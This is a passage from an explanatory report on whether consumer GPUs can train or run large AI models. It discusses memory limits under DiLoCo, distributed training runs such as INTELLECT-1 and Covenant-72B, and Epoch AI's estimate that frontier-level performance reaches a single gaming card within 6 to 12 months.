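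DiLoCo still requires every participant to hold a full copy of the model, so it does not solve the memory problem. At 16 bytes per parameter, 13 billion parameters take 208 GB. Participants could offload most of that or each take a few of the layers, but if they split the layers, they would have to communicate constantly again. If eight cards shared this model, each could process about 8,600 tokens a second. A card holding middle layers would have to send roughly 20 KB per token, so a 100-megabit upload could handle only about 600 tokens a second without compression.

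The largest models trained from scratch over the internet used much better hardware than a consumer GPU. Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens in November 2024, using DiLoCo and up to 112 H100s on three continents. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Participants in both projects contributed data-centre GPUs, so these runs show that training can work over slow links but provide little evidence about training on cards with 32 GB of memory.

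Reinforcement learning may suit consumer GPUs better, because much of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which participants can do separately. In 2025, Prime Intellect used volunteers' GPUs this way for INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion parameters, but the project improved an existing model instead of training one from scratch.

Consumer cards also lose efficiency when linked within a single building. Nvidia's driver blocks direct transfers between GeForce cards, so data must pass through system memory. Luo and colleagues modified the driver, which raised the one-way transfer speed between cards from 31.5 to 56 GB a second, and connected their servers with a 400-gigabit network. The computing speed per card still fell from 238 to 192 trillion FLOP/s when they expanded from 24 cards to 96.

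### How soon a home card can run frontier-level models

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year. Epoch AI's text, as archived by the Longterm Wiki, puts the lag at 6 to 12 months. It compares the best models of any size with the best open models that fit on one top gaming card (up to about 40 billion parameters for the RTX 5090). The benchmarks cover science questions, general knowledge and users' preferences between chatbots.

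This finding is about running models that companies trained in data centres. Training a 40-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens requires 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take one RTX 5090 almost 500 years even at the speed Luo and colleagues achieved.

Better cards explain only a small part of the short lag. The memory of the top GeForce card grew by a third between 2020 and 2025, from 24 GB to 32 GB, while the models that fit on it improved greatly. They improved mainly because developers trained small models on more and better text, often including text written by larger models. The lag could therefore stay short even if the next consumer cards come late and have little extra memory, as long as companies keep releasing good small models.

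Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. The original comparison also assumed that an RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500, about a third of its price in autumn 2026.
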